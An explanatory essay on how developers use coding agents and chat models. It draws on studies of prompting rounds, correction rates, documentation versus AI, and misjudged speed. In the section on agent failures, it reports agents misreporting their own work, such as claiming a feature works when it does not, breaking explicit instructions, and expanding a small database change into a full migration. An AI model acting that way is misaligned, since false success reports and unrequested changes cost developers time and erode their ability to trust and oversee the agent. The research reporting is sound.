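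Most of these sessions came from small personal projects, and two-thirds of the projects had a single contributor. Developers in larger projects also left details out at first. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to before. The developers sent an average of 8.2 prompts per issue, 11.2 for a new feature and 6.3 for a bug. Of the prompts for code, 52% were requests to revise something the agent had already written.

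The developers often didn't share what they knew about the project until the agent got something wrong. They included facts that the agent could not have learned from the issue or its surroundings in 49% of prompts asking for new code and 65% of prompts asking for a revision. Kumar and colleagues compare this to how good engineering managers assign work, leaving the details to the engineer and giving feedback afterwards. They also note that it is hard to predict which facts will matter, and tedious to write them all down.

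Developers would probably never put some of what they know into a prompt. One participant noticed a test command running slowly and knew from experience that the tests must be failing. Instead of explaining this to the agent, the participant started working on the problem by hand while the agent slowly reached the same conclusion.

### Keeping project knowledge in files

Developers can put the explanations they keep repeating into files that the agent reads. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes using such files with Claude Code to build a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation in 70 days of part-time work. One file of about 660 lines, loaded into every session, listed the project's conventions and known failure modes. Another 53 files, used when a task called for them, described individual parts of the system or set up specialised agents for those parts. Together the files totalled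 about 26,000 lines, nearly a quarter of the program's length.

Over 80% of the 2,801 prompts in the project had 100 words or fewer. Vasilopoulos considers this consistent with the idea that stored context reduces the need to explain things in the prompt. This is weak evidence because short prompts are normal anyway. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, which came from various projects, only 9% of messages were longer than 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 English words. Nobody built the same program without the stored context for comparison.

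One episode shows more clearly how the files can save rounds. The developer needed several attempts to work out which messages between players' computers had to arrive reliably and which could occasionally get lost. Vasilopoulos then had the lessons written up in a 126-line document. For the next feature of this kind, the agent followed the document and got the delivery rules right on the first attempt.

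Maintaining the files took one to two hours a week, or 13 to 26 seconds for each of the 2,801 prompts over ten weeks. The files make up for this time if they save about half a minute of explanation per prompt or occasionally prevent a failed round. This estimate excludes the work of creating the files, which Claude Code did at Vasilopoulos's direction.

The files also caused errors when they went out of date. At least twice, the agent relied on an old description and wrote code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case it connected the game's damage calculations to data fields that the project had already replaced. The code looked correct, and the fault was found only in testing.

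Vasilopoulos, a chemist by background, suggests that experienced developers would gain less from protection against basic mistakes than from consistency in a program too large to remember. Files like these could give a model some of what the maintainers in METR's first trial knew from memory, but someone would first have to write it down.

### When another round is worth it

Simple arithmetic shows how good the model has to be for chat to save time. Suppose a round takes $r$ minutes, which is $p + w + c$ in the time account, and produces usable code with probability $q$. The same task takes $M$ minutes by hand. If every round has the same chance of success and the developer continues until one succeeds, the average number of rounds is $1/q$. A model that succeeds one time in four needs four rounds on average. The expected time is therefore $r/q$, and chat is faster on average only if

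$$\frac{r}{q} < M, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{r}{M}$$

Prompting saves time on average only if each round's chance of success is larger than the fraction of the manual time that the round takes. For example, a round that takes a tenth as long as doing the task by hand has to succeed more than one time in ten.

Most people don't continue forever. Suppose the developer gives up after $k$ failed rounds and then does the whole task by hand. The chance of $k$ failures in a row is $s = (1-q)^k$, and the average number of rounds falls to $(1-s)/q$. The expected time becomes

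$$E_k = (1-s)\,\frac{r}{q} + s\,M$$

This is a weighted average of $r/q$ and $M$, so it is smaller than $M$ exactly when $r/q$ is. A limit on the number of rounds changes how much time the developer gains or loses, but it can't turn a loss into a gain.

The following two cases use invented numbers to illustrate this.

| | A longer task | An expert's short task |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand, $M$ | 60 min | 15 min |
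| Time per round, $r$ | 10 min | 8 min |
| Chance that a round succeeds, $q$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance needed to break even, $r/M$ | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Expected time with no limit on rounds | 20 min | 20 min |
| Expected time with a limit of three rounds | 25 min | 19 min |
| Average result with the limit | 35 min saved | 4 min lost |

In the longer task, all three rounds fail one time in eight, so the expected time is $0.875 \times 20 + 0.125 \times 60 = 25$ minutes. In the expert's task, all three rounds fail about 22% of the time, so the expected time is $0.784 \times 20 + 0.216 \times 15 \approx 19$ minutes.

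The expert loses time mainly because the task takes only 15 minutes by hand, though the model also does slightly worse for the expert. With the same model and the same eight-minute rounds, a developer who needed 60 minutes by hand would finish in about 29. In METR's first trial, the slowdown was also larger on tasks that developers knew well.

Individual tasks can turn out very differently from the average. In the longer task, a developer who is unlucky three times spends 90 minutes on an hour's work, even though chat cuts the average time by more than half. The expert finishes 40% of the tasks in eight minutes, about half the usual time, but still loses time on average.

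The chance of success might also fall after each failure. Time already spent doesn't affect whether to try once more or finish by hand. One more try, followed by manual work if it fails, takes an expected $r + (1-q)M$ minutes, where $q$ is now the chance that the next round succeeds. This is less than $M$ only if $q$ is above $r/M$, the same condition as before. If $q$ keeps falling, the developer should stop as soon as it drops below $r/M$, which is one in six in the 60-minute task. If the chance of success goes from 50% to 30% to 15%, the developer should make two attempts and then write the code by hand.

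The chance of success can fall from one attempt to the next even if the model performs just as well in every round. Suppose a model solves half of all tasks in 80% of attempts and can never solve the other half. If the developer can't tell the two kinds of task apart beforehand, the first attempt has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the task is probably one the model can't solve, so the second attempt has only a 13% chance.

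The rule also leaves out several things that affect real tasks. One is the clean-up that successful code usually needs. If this takes time $f$, the threshold rises to $r/(M-f)$. The 40-minute task described earlier, with ten-minute rounds and five minutes of clean-up, needs a success rate of 10/35, or about 29%, which matches its break-even point of three and a half rounds.

A failed attempt may still produce something useful, such as a working test or the location of the fault. For an expert who tries chat once and then works by hand, chat breaks even if a failed round shortens the manual work by about three minutes. If the expert can use three of the eight minutes in each round for other work, the task needs about 13 minutes of attention, compared with 15 by hand, although it still takes 19 minutes from start to finish.

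The same arithmetic shows how much effort to put into a prompt. Suppose a short prompt takes two minutes to write and succeeds half the time, while a detailed one takes eight minutes and succeeds 80% of the time. If waiting and checking take six minutes a round, the expected time is 16 minutes with the short prompt and 17.5 with the detailed one. If they take 12 minutes, it is 28 minutes with the short prompt and 25 with the detailed one. A developer who asks for a small function and can check it immediately therefore loses little by leaving details out, but one who asks an agent to change many files has more reason to write a careful request.

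### How often developers correct the output

Baumann and colleagues counted corrections in the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, their collection of almost 18,000 agent sessions. Developers pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it while it was working in another 4.5%. These rates come only from the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the collection.

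Pushback includes corrections that add missing information or change direction, refusals of the agent's work, and reports that the code is broken. The agent could prevent some of these by asking questions first, but Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Pushback was most common in work on user interfaces and on version-control data, at 74% of prompts each, though most of the version-control prompts came from one project. The rate for user interfaces is probably high because a developer can picture a page more easily than describe it.

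Developers also discard much of the code. Of all the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in the committed version, or 65.4% excluding lines that the agent later replaced itself. People deleted about 30% of the lines before committing. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions, and in 92 the code had not reappeared in the commit in any form, so developers had mostly thrown it away rather than moved it.

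The collection has several limits. The developers chose to install a tool that publishes their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own project. The collection also excludes sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent wrote, so the most complete failures are missing.

A language model also labelled which prompts were pushback, and its labels matched people's on 79% of a sample of 100 prompts. If all its mistakes went in one direction, the true pushback rate could be as low as about 25% or as high as 67%. Mistakes in both directions would largely cancel out, because the measured rate is close to half.

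Other papers still quote the first SWE-chat release, from April 2026. For example, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites pushback in 41% of turns and a 44% survival rate for agent-written code. The survival rate in the newer version is 59.4%. Agents may have improved between April and September, but the collection also tripled in size, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The two releases therefore describe different groups of developers using different tools.

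If about half of all turns need no correction, $q$ is roughly one half, and chat saves time when a round takes less than half as long as the manual work. This is only a rough guess, because many prompts ask a question or request a routine operation and produce no code to accept. Some pushback also comes from developers who changed their minds, and some faults never show up because developers fix them without telling the agent.

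### What goes wrong and who fixes it

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* classifies the failures that lead to such replies. The researchers combined the first SWE-chat release with a newer collection from the source that Tang and colleagues used, so these studies share some sessions. A language model searched 20,574 sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. Two reviewers checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

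By this count, problems are much rarer than the pushback rate suggests. There were 0.13 episodes per user message in code editors (about one in eight messages) and 0.05 with command-line agents (about one in 20). One episode can contain several objections, and the researchers discarded almost half of the candidate episodes because the conversation didn't clearly support them.

An episode could have more than one form, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

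| What the agent did | All episodes | In code editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
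| Ran malformed commands | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Vague prompts explain only some of these failures. The model that labelled the episodes attributed 15% of them to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction, and 36% to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. In one case, a developer asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration process. Another 27% had no identifiable cause. More complete prompts can therefore avoid some corrective rounds, but probably not most.

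These cause labels are less reliable than the labels for what happened. The model matched the experts' cause labels 72% of the time, and two human experts gave the same cause for only 65% of episodes. The method also misses faults that developers fix without comment, such as small coding errors they repair directly in an editor, so faulty code is probably more common than the table suggests.

Misreported work takes especially long to handle because it hides the need for another round of prompting. For example, the agent might report that a feature works when it doesn't. The developer therefore has to test each claim of success, which adds time even in rounds where the agent was right.

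In 90.5% of episodes, the harm was limited to the developer's effort and trust, with no damage to the project. The researchers could see a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, partly because people report failures more often than they confirm that something works. In 91% of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The 6% figure is probably too low, because the researchers counted only takeovers that the developer mentioned in the chat.

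Problems became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026. Among the remaining problems, a larger share involved agents violating instructions or misreporting their work, and a smaller share involved faulty code or wrong diagnoses. Developers using newer tools may therefore use fewer corrective prompts to fix code that doesn't run and more to get the agent to do what they asked.

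### Whether results get worse in long conversations

Under the break-even rule, a developer should stop prompting once the chance of success has fallen far enough, so it matters whether models do worse as a conversation goes on. Laban and colleagues tested a version of this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took fully specified tasks, including some programming tasks, split the instructions into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time.

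In more than 200,000 simulated conversations covering six kinds of task, models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instructions over several messages than when they received them all at once. Their best attempts were only slightly worse, but their results were much less consistent. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early, and then rely too heavily on that answer.

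This resembles how developers write prompts, except that the simulated users only added requirements. A real developer might also point out an error, such as the code ignoring the currency. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may lose much less.

Logs of real sessions are consistent with the model getting worse over a long session, but they can't confirm it. Tang and colleagues found that failure reports became more common as sessions went on. In one group of longer sessions, which mostly consisted of debugging, they rose from 44% of messages to 60%. But a session often continues because something is still broken, so failure reports would become more common in long sessions even if the model never got worse.

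*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tests newer models by turning recorded coding sessions into tasks in which a language model plays the original developer, with the same goals and objections. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each worked on 58 of these tasks. The best model depended on how the developer specified the work, for example by giving details at the start or raising requests only when certain situations came up.

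The test also lowers an agent's score for extra rounds. If the original developer sent four messages, including the opening request, and the simulated developer needs eight with a new agent, that agent's score is multiplied by 4/8. The results therefore compare how well models serve a developer who reveals requirements gradually, but they don't measure whether a model gets worse during a conversation.

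In another experiment, Kim and colleagues tested how an agent performs when it is given the developer's objections beforehand. They listed the actions that developers had objected to in 89 recorded sessions, then instructed one version of Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, to avoid these actions and another to repeat them. The first version scored better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of a more complete first prompt, since an ordinary agent would not deliberately repeat mistakes. Even so, the agent with advance warning did worse on about a quarter of the tasks.

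### Moderate and heavy use of chat at SAP

The most direct evidence on how many prompts are too many comes from a study at the software company SAP. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) reports on 22 employees who did short tasks, including writing and debugging Java code, writing tests, summarising an email and suggesting ideas for team activities. Half of them worked without GitHub Copilot in their first session, and everyone had it in the second. Copilot's default model was GPT-4o.

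People who used only chat finished sooner than people without Copilot and completed more of the tasks. The statistical estimate is about 36% less time, but it holds the number of prompts and the perceived workload constant, so it doesn't show how much time an average chat user saved.

Tasks without Copilot took 343 seconds on average. Tasks done with chat took less time than this on average with up to six prompts, and mostly more with seven or more. Autocomplete saved time for up to 13 suggestions. Participants who used both on the same task saved no significant time. The recordings suggest that they mostly switched because the first method had not worked.

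These results match the break-even rule's prediction for small tasks. Six prompts in less than 343 seconds is under a minute per prompt. The number six is specific to tasks that take about six minutes. On a task that takes two hours by hand, a developer could send far more prompts and still save time, provided that each round stays short.

Participants also chose how many prompts to send. Someone with a difficult task would probably need more prompts and more time, whether or not the extra prompts slowed them down. The comparison with 343 seconds doesn't correct for this, because that figure is an average over easy and hard tasks. Some people who sent eight prompts might have taken even longer by hand. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that time spent refining prompts may explain the longer times, but only a trial that randomly assigned the number of prompts could show this.

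### Restarting, splitting the task or finishing by hand

After several failed prompts, the developer can start a new conversation, ask for a smaller piece of the work, or write the code by hand. People usually send another prompt. The developers that Kumar and colleagues watched rejected the agent's changes only 10% of the time, and went back to an earlier point in the conversation on 15% of issues. One developer later warned that repeatedly asking for fixes can waste time on the wrong path, and advised people to "just explain the task in more detail" or go back.

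Starting a new conversation removes the failed attempts from the text the model works from. The developer has to explain the task again, but can include everything learned so far. Laban and colleagues found that models given all the pieces of the instructions in one message did nearly as well as with the original instructions. This suggests gathering the requirements and corrections into a single new prompt.

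Some developers seem to restart for this reason. Tang and colleagues compared the last message of each session with the first message of the next one in the same project. Developers tended to continue the same kind of work, but complaints that an earlier fix had failed rarely carried over. Such a complaint was followed by another about five times as often as chance would predict within a session, but only 1.2 times as often between sessions.

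Vasilopoulos's rule is that when a long session of debugging one part of the program fails, it is faster to write a specialised agent with knowledge of that part and start again. In one case, two players' computers calculated different results for the same event. The debugging session filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) five times and involved 84 code edits. A specialised agent with a 915-line description of the relevant design then found three errors that five earlier attempts had missed, helped by the developer having already narrowed down the problem.

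Splitting a task into smaller requests gives the model less to get wrong in each one. Suppose a change has three parts and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, so it gets all three right in one attempt only about half the time. If the developer starts over after every failure, the change takes an average of about two large rounds, or 3.75 small rounds if they request the parts one by one. Splitting therefore saves time if a small round takes less than about half as long as a large one. The advantage shrinks if the developer can keep the correct parts of a failed attempt and ask for only the wrong part again.

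In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers who divided the work into steps resolved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who gave the AI the whole issue at once. Developers who worked in steps used more prompts per issue (11 against seven) but fewer per resolved issue (about 13 against 18). These figures come from only a few dozen issues, and the developers chose their own approach. Those who worked in steps also read the existing code more often, so they may have understood the problem better from the start. The researchers didn't compare how long the two approaches took.

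Developers can also finish the work by hand without throwing away what the model wrote. In the same study, developers resolved 11 of the 14 issues in which they wrote some code themselves, but only five of the 15 in which they wrote none. In most of the 14 they only edited the agent's code. Developers may be more likely to make such edits when the agent is close to a solution, which would explain part of the difference. A small edit can also take less time than another prompt. Fixing the shop's price function by hand takes a minute at most, while describing the fault to the model, waiting for a new version and reading it would probably take longer.

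## Asking a model compared with writing the code or reading the documentation

How long a task takes by hand depends mostly on what the developer already knows. Developers can change a file they wrote last month from memory, but to use a library they have never used before, they have to learn how it works from its documentation or the web, or else ask a model for the code.

In a survey that Stack Overflow (2026) published in March, 58% of respondents used both AI and technical documentation, while only 1% used AI alone. Experienced developers still turned to documentation first.

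Suppose the developer of the online shop wants stored prices to expire after an hour, which takes about ten lines of code. In the file they wrote themselves, they save the time next to each price and compare it with the clock. If the shop runs on several servers that share the prices, those ten or so lines have to call a storage library the developer has never used.

The library's function accepts an expiry time, and the developer passes 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour. But this library counts in milliseconds, so each price expires after 3.6 seconds. Customers still see the right prices, but the shop keeps requesting them from the slow outside service. The developer could make this mistake on any of the three routes, by remembering how another library works, missing a line in the documentation, or accepting a model's wrong answer.

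| Route | What the developer has to know | What can go wrong | What they learn for next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from memory | The library and the surrounding code | They misremember a detail, or it has changed | Usually little |
| Reading documentation or searching | What to look for and what it is called | They miss the right page or copy an example that doesn't fit | How the library works, including parts they don't need yet |
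| Asking a model | How to describe the result and how to test it | They accept a fault they can't recognise | Anything from nothing to a good understanding, depending on what they ask |

### The same ten lines in a known file and an unknown library

Suppose a change in the file the developer knows takes ten minutes by hand. A round of prompting takes six minutes, with two to write the request, one to wait and three to check the answer. Under the break-even rule, the model has to succeed on more than 60% of attempts to save time. Reading documentation doesn't help, because the developer has nothing to look up.

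With the unknown library, the change takes 50 minutes by hand: 30 to read the documentation, ten to write the code and ten to fix mistakes. A round of prompting also takes longer, about 12 minutes, because the developer has to look up each call in the answer to check it. But the model now has to succeed only 24% of the time for prompting to take no longer than working by hand. If it succeeds half the time, the expected time is 24 minutes, less than half the time by hand.

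These invented numbers illustrate how one developer can lose time with a model in the morning and save time with it in the afternoon. Most of the saving comes from shortening the 30 minutes of reading. A developer who also skips the check saves more time but is more likely to miss the error in the expiry time.

### Familiar and unfamiliar work in the METR trial

METR's first trial, in which experienced maintainers were slower with the AI tools of early 2025, gives some support to this pattern. Developers in the second half of the trial rated how familiar each task was and how much reference material it would need. Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on tasks that needed little reference material, and also on familiar tasks.

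This evidence is only suggestive. Splitting half of the trial's 246 tasks by rating and then by AI access leaves roughly 30 in each group. Becker and colleagues' description of the reference scale also doesn't match its labels, so readers have to rely on their summary for the direction of that result.

Some of the search engines that developers could use when AI was forbidden also use AI internally. This may have helped them most on unfamiliar tasks, where they had the most to look up. If so, the trial understates how much a chat model helps on those tasks compared with documentation alone.

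The developers' comments fit the ratings. One developer, who was using Git hooks for the first time (scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically, for example before it saves a change), estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. If a round of prompting takes ten minutes, it only has to succeed more than about one time in 18 to beat three hours of work by hand. But the three hours are the developer's own guess, and these developers misjudged their overall speed with AI.

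Another developer didn't know how to write a particular web interface test and got a solution the third time they asked Cursor. Even maintainers don't know every part of their own project. One asked how the project tested outdated features, and Cursor found a helper function they hadn't known existed. But a developer who maintains a specialised part of the code said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

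### Early comparisons with search and Stack Overflow

Before chat models became common, Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig (2021) compared these approaches in *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language*. They gave 31 developers a plugin for the Python editor PyCharm. Developers typed a request in English and chose between short snippets generated by a model and snippets a search engine found on Stack Overflow. The developers did some tasks with the plugin and others without it.

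The plugin did not significantly change how fast or how correctly developers worked. The estimated effect on time was under 1%, with a standard error of roughly 5%, so a large saving is unlikely. Developers tended to choose generated code for basic operations, such as opening a file or sorting a list, and code written by other people for work with several steps, such as drawing a chart.

Students did better with ChatGPT than with Stack Overflow on some kinds of task, but not all. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Which is a better programming assistant?*, divided 44 students between the two tools and scored their work out of 100. On algorithm puzzles, the ChatGPT group averaged 38.7 against the Stack Overflow group's 5.0 and worked faster. On a task that used image-processing libraries, the ChatGPT group averaged 56.2 against 27.4, and both groups took about the same time.

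On debugging, the Stack Overflow group scored higher, 84.2 against 65.9, again in about the same time. The students' comments suggest this was because Stack Overflow had plenty of advice on explicit error messages, though few answers to the specific puzzles.

Nam, Macvean and colleagues (2023), in *In-IDE Generation-based Information Support with a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanations with web search. They asked 32 people to modify code that used two unfamiliar Python libraries, one for charts and one for 3D graphics. The tool, which ran inside the editor, explained highlighted code, described library functions and answered questions, but had no feature for generating code. It used GPT-3.5 because GPT-4, the researchers' original choice, took too long to answer.

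People completed more of the tasks with the tool than with a search engine, though the benefit varied with their experience. The researchers made searching harder than it often is by removing all comments from the code and keeping technical terms out of the instructions, so that nobody could find the answer by searching for them. For example, the task said "make the bunny" do something because the word "transform" would have given away the function's name.

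### Anthropic's trial with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) report Anthropic's randomised trial in full in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The trial used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program starts several operations and does other work while some of them wait. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones.

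Every participant received starter code and a short explanation of the Trio concepts they needed, and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to both tasks when asked. The explanation was much shorter than ordinary documentation and covered exactly what the tasks required, which probably made working without AI faster than it would be with most new libraries.

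All participants had used Python for more than a year and had never used Trio. Of the 52, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, though Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". Most worked as freelance or professional developers. They were fairly experienced programmers who were new to this library, unlike the METR maintainers, who knew their code very well.

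People with AI took about 23 minutes on average, and people without it took about 25. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time, so the trial could not show whether AI saved time. Four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second task within the limit, while everyone with AI finished it. If the researchers counted those four at 35 minutes, they underestimated how long the work takes without AI. If each had needed another ten minutes, the average saving would have been about three and a half minutes instead of two.

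The assistant could have solved both tasks in seconds, but many people used it in ways that took much longer. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing queries, nearly a third of the time allowed, and a single query could take six minutes. Nine of the 25 people whose recordings the researchers could analyse never asked for code and mostly asked for explanations. People who pasted the model's code finished fastest, while those who retyped it took about as long as people without AI.

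Shen and Tamkin sorted the participants into six ways of using the assistant, and the results differed widely between them.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the model write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
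| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| No AI | 26 | about 25 min | 67% |

The people who repeatedly asked the model to debug their code sent between five and 15 queries. They were slower than the average person without AI, and they learned the least. Leaving them out lowers the average time from 23.5 minutes to 22 minutes for the remaining 20 people. Repeated prompting may therefore have reduced the time saved, although people also ask for more help when they are already stuck. Each group had only two to seven people, so one unusual participant can change its average a lot.

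The quiz had 14 questions on concepts, reading code and debugging, and nobody could use AI for it. Out of 27 points, people who had used AI scored 4.15 lower than those who had not, and they scored lower at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more, especially about debugging, because they had to fix more errors. The median participant made three errors without AI and one with it. Some of the errors come from misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting to tell the program to wait for a function's result. Someone who finds such a mistake without AI has to learn how Trio handles waiting, which the quiz tested.

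In a pilot with 20 people, those with AI finished significantly faster, but those without it were losing time on ordinary Python syntax, such as how to format a string. The researchers added hints about this syntax before the main trial, and the clear time advantage disappeared. The pilot was small, so chance could explain the change. Another possible explanation is that the model had mainly been supplying details that a few lines of reference text could supply just as well.

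GPT-4o is much weaker than current models, but that matters less here because it could already solve both tasks. A coding agent that edits the file itself would shorten the time spent writing queries and pasting answers. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with an agent, because they would participate less.

### Recent comparisons with professional developers

Few recent experiments compare AI with search or documentation among experienced programmers. *More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, reports an experiment with 69 participants, of whom only 14 were professionals and the rest were students and researchers. Each person did one task with any AI tools they liked and another with any online resources, such as Stack Overflow, except AI, with up to 75 minutes per task. The professionals and researchers wrote a program to manage a gift list and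 added features to a 113-line Snake game.

The median share of the task completed was more than twice as high with AI. The experiment found no strong evidence of a difference in completion time, but that is a weak measure under a time limit, because someone who runs out of time with half the work done gets the same figure as someone who finishes in the last minute. The amount completed is therefore a better guide to speed here. People who used AI answered slightly fewer questions about their own code correctly, with a median of 87.5% against 100% for those without it.

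Borg and colleagues' experiment on how easily developers could extend other people's code, *Echoes of AI* (2025), also began with a timed task. Participants with AI finished this first task in 30.7% less time at the median. Many found the web application's technology unfamiliar and said that AI helped them get started. Almost all were professionals, so this is some of the best evidence that experienced people gain speed on unfamiliar technology. But only the second stage, in which other developers extended the code, was randomised, so differences between the groups may explain part of the speedup.

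All of these studies used small tasks in code that was new to the participants, whereas METR found a slowdown among experts working in their own large projects. None of these studies timed the same people when they returned to a library weeks later.

### How learning changes the cost of later tasks

Reading documentation can take longer at first but save time later, because the developer learns things that the next task will need. In the shop example, the developer who read about the storage library needed 50 minutes for the first change. Suppose each later change through the same library takes them 20 minutes by hand, while a developer who asks the model every time and learns nothing needs 24 minutes for each change, including the first. From the eighth change onwards, the developer who read the documentation has spent less time in total.

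Knowing the library also makes prompting faster. Someone who has read the documentation can check an answer in four minutes instead of eight, which shortens a round from 12 minutes to eight. They also know which details to put in the prompt, which might raise the chance of success from 50% to 60%. Each later change then takes about 13 minutes, and by the fourth change the reading has saved as much time as it took. It takes more time than it saves for a developer who will use the library only once, or who forgets what they read before the next change.

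Developers who ask a model can still learn. In the Anthropic trial, the seven people who asked only about concepts scored 65% on the quiz, about the same as people without AI, and took roughly three minutes less on the tasks. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the trial didn't measure whether people with lower scores would later work more slowly.

Little evidence covers longer periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments repeatedly find better immediate results with AI but no improvement, or a decline, in what people can then do without it. The outcome varies widely with how people use the AI. Companies' usage records cover far more people than these experiments, but they don't measure what anyone learned.

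*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. People whose records had stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had belonged to teams for two elite contests. The elite contestants may have used AI to practise more, while others may have used it to avoid practice. The data can't show that AI caused the slower improvement, because people who are struggling to improve may be more likely to use it.

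Becker and colleagues point out that developers who use AI for a long time may become slower without it. If they lose skill in this way, a trial would measure a larger time saving from AI even if they worked no faster with it than they did before the loss.

Lost or missing skill matters most when developers take on work they couldn't do unaided. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 36.9% described work that had been out of reach or impractical. The researchers warn that developers who don't learn as they work may approve work they can't judge. In the shop example, such a developer would have no reason to question the number 3,600.

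### When a model is a better guide than the documentation

Asking a model for guidance helps most when the developer doesn't know what to search for. Someone who wants to turn a 3D bunny on its side may not know that the library's term for this is "transformation", but they can describe the result to a model and highlight the relevant code. A model can also explain a new library by comparing it with a familiar one. One participant in the Anthropic trial asked whether Trio, a library for asynchronous programming, worked like asyncio, Python's standard one.

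A model that answers from its training may be wrong about a rarely used library or one that has recently changed. Nam and colleagues chose less common libraries because models tend to answer better about popular ones. An agent can avoid some of these errors by opening the current documentation before it writes code. The developer can then ask for the line that gives a detail such as the unit of an expiry time, and checking that line is much quicker than reading the whole manual.

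How well a model writes code also depends on the library and its documentation. *Declarative by Design, Assistable Only by Convention* (2026) proposes scoring programming frameworks by how well AI assistants write correct code for them from the documentation alone. The score multiplies a measure of whether the code has the right structure by a measure of whether it works, so code that has the right structure but fails every test scores zero.

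Documentation works better than a chat model when the developer has to carry out steps on a screen. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), some participants gave up on ChatGPT's written instructions for setting up access to GitHub's API because the text couldn't show them where to click and they had to keep working out what it meant. They went to GitHub's own documentation or Stack Overflow instead. Developers also turn to other people when a model's answer fails. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 35% of respondents said they visited the site after running into problems with AI answers.

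Better documentation may help newcomers more than adding a chatbot to ordinary documentation. *Restructure This* (2026) tested VisDoc, an AI tool that reorganises a project's introductory documents into a step-by-step visual guide. Seven newcomers used only VisDoc. Seven others had the ordinary documents, and all chose to use ChatGPT too. The VisDoc group completed 20 of its 21 tasks, and the ChatGPT group completed 13 of 21. They had trouble writing precise prompts and received incomplete or invented instructions. The study is weak evidence about experts, who already know which steps come next, because it had only 14 participants, all new to the project.

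## What developers believe about their speed, and their own accounts

A developer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took but has to guess how long it would have taken without AI. METR's first trial is the best check on such guesses because the researchers could compare them with measured times.

### Forecasts and measurements in the METR trial

Before each coin flip, developers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. The forecasts averaged about 112 minutes without AI and 85 with it, a 24% reduction. After the trial, each developer estimated how much AI had changed their times overall. The average estimate, which Becker and colleagues weighted by the number of tasks each developer had finished, was a 20% reduction. The measured times were 19% longer with AI.

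Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut in completion time and machine-learning researchers 38%. They knew the trial's design, the projects and how many of the developers had used such tools before, and the researchers offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. They hadn't done any of the tasks, so their error can't have come from how the work felt. They may have relied on earlier studies, most of which had found large gains.

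Developers were better at comparing tasks than at estimating their overall time savings. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings. A developer's opinion that AI will help more with one task than another is therefore more useful than their opinion that it saves them 20% overall.

### Why the work may have felt faster

Working with AI may take less effort, and people may mistake that for less time. One participant "didn't really think about some of the problems" when using AI. Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudged speed alone explains why 69% of the developers kept using Cursor afterwards. But they didn't ask developers to rate the effort of each task, so they can't tell whether people misjudged their time most on the tasks that felt easier.

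Developers may also overlook the time they spend prompting, waiting and checking, because this work comes in short stretches while the model's code arrives all at once. In the labelled recordings, waiting and reviewing took about 13% of the time, or 16 minutes of a 119-minute task. Forgetting all of that would explain less than half of the 39-minute gap between the estimated and measured times. Time spent on prompts and failed attempts could explain some of the rest.

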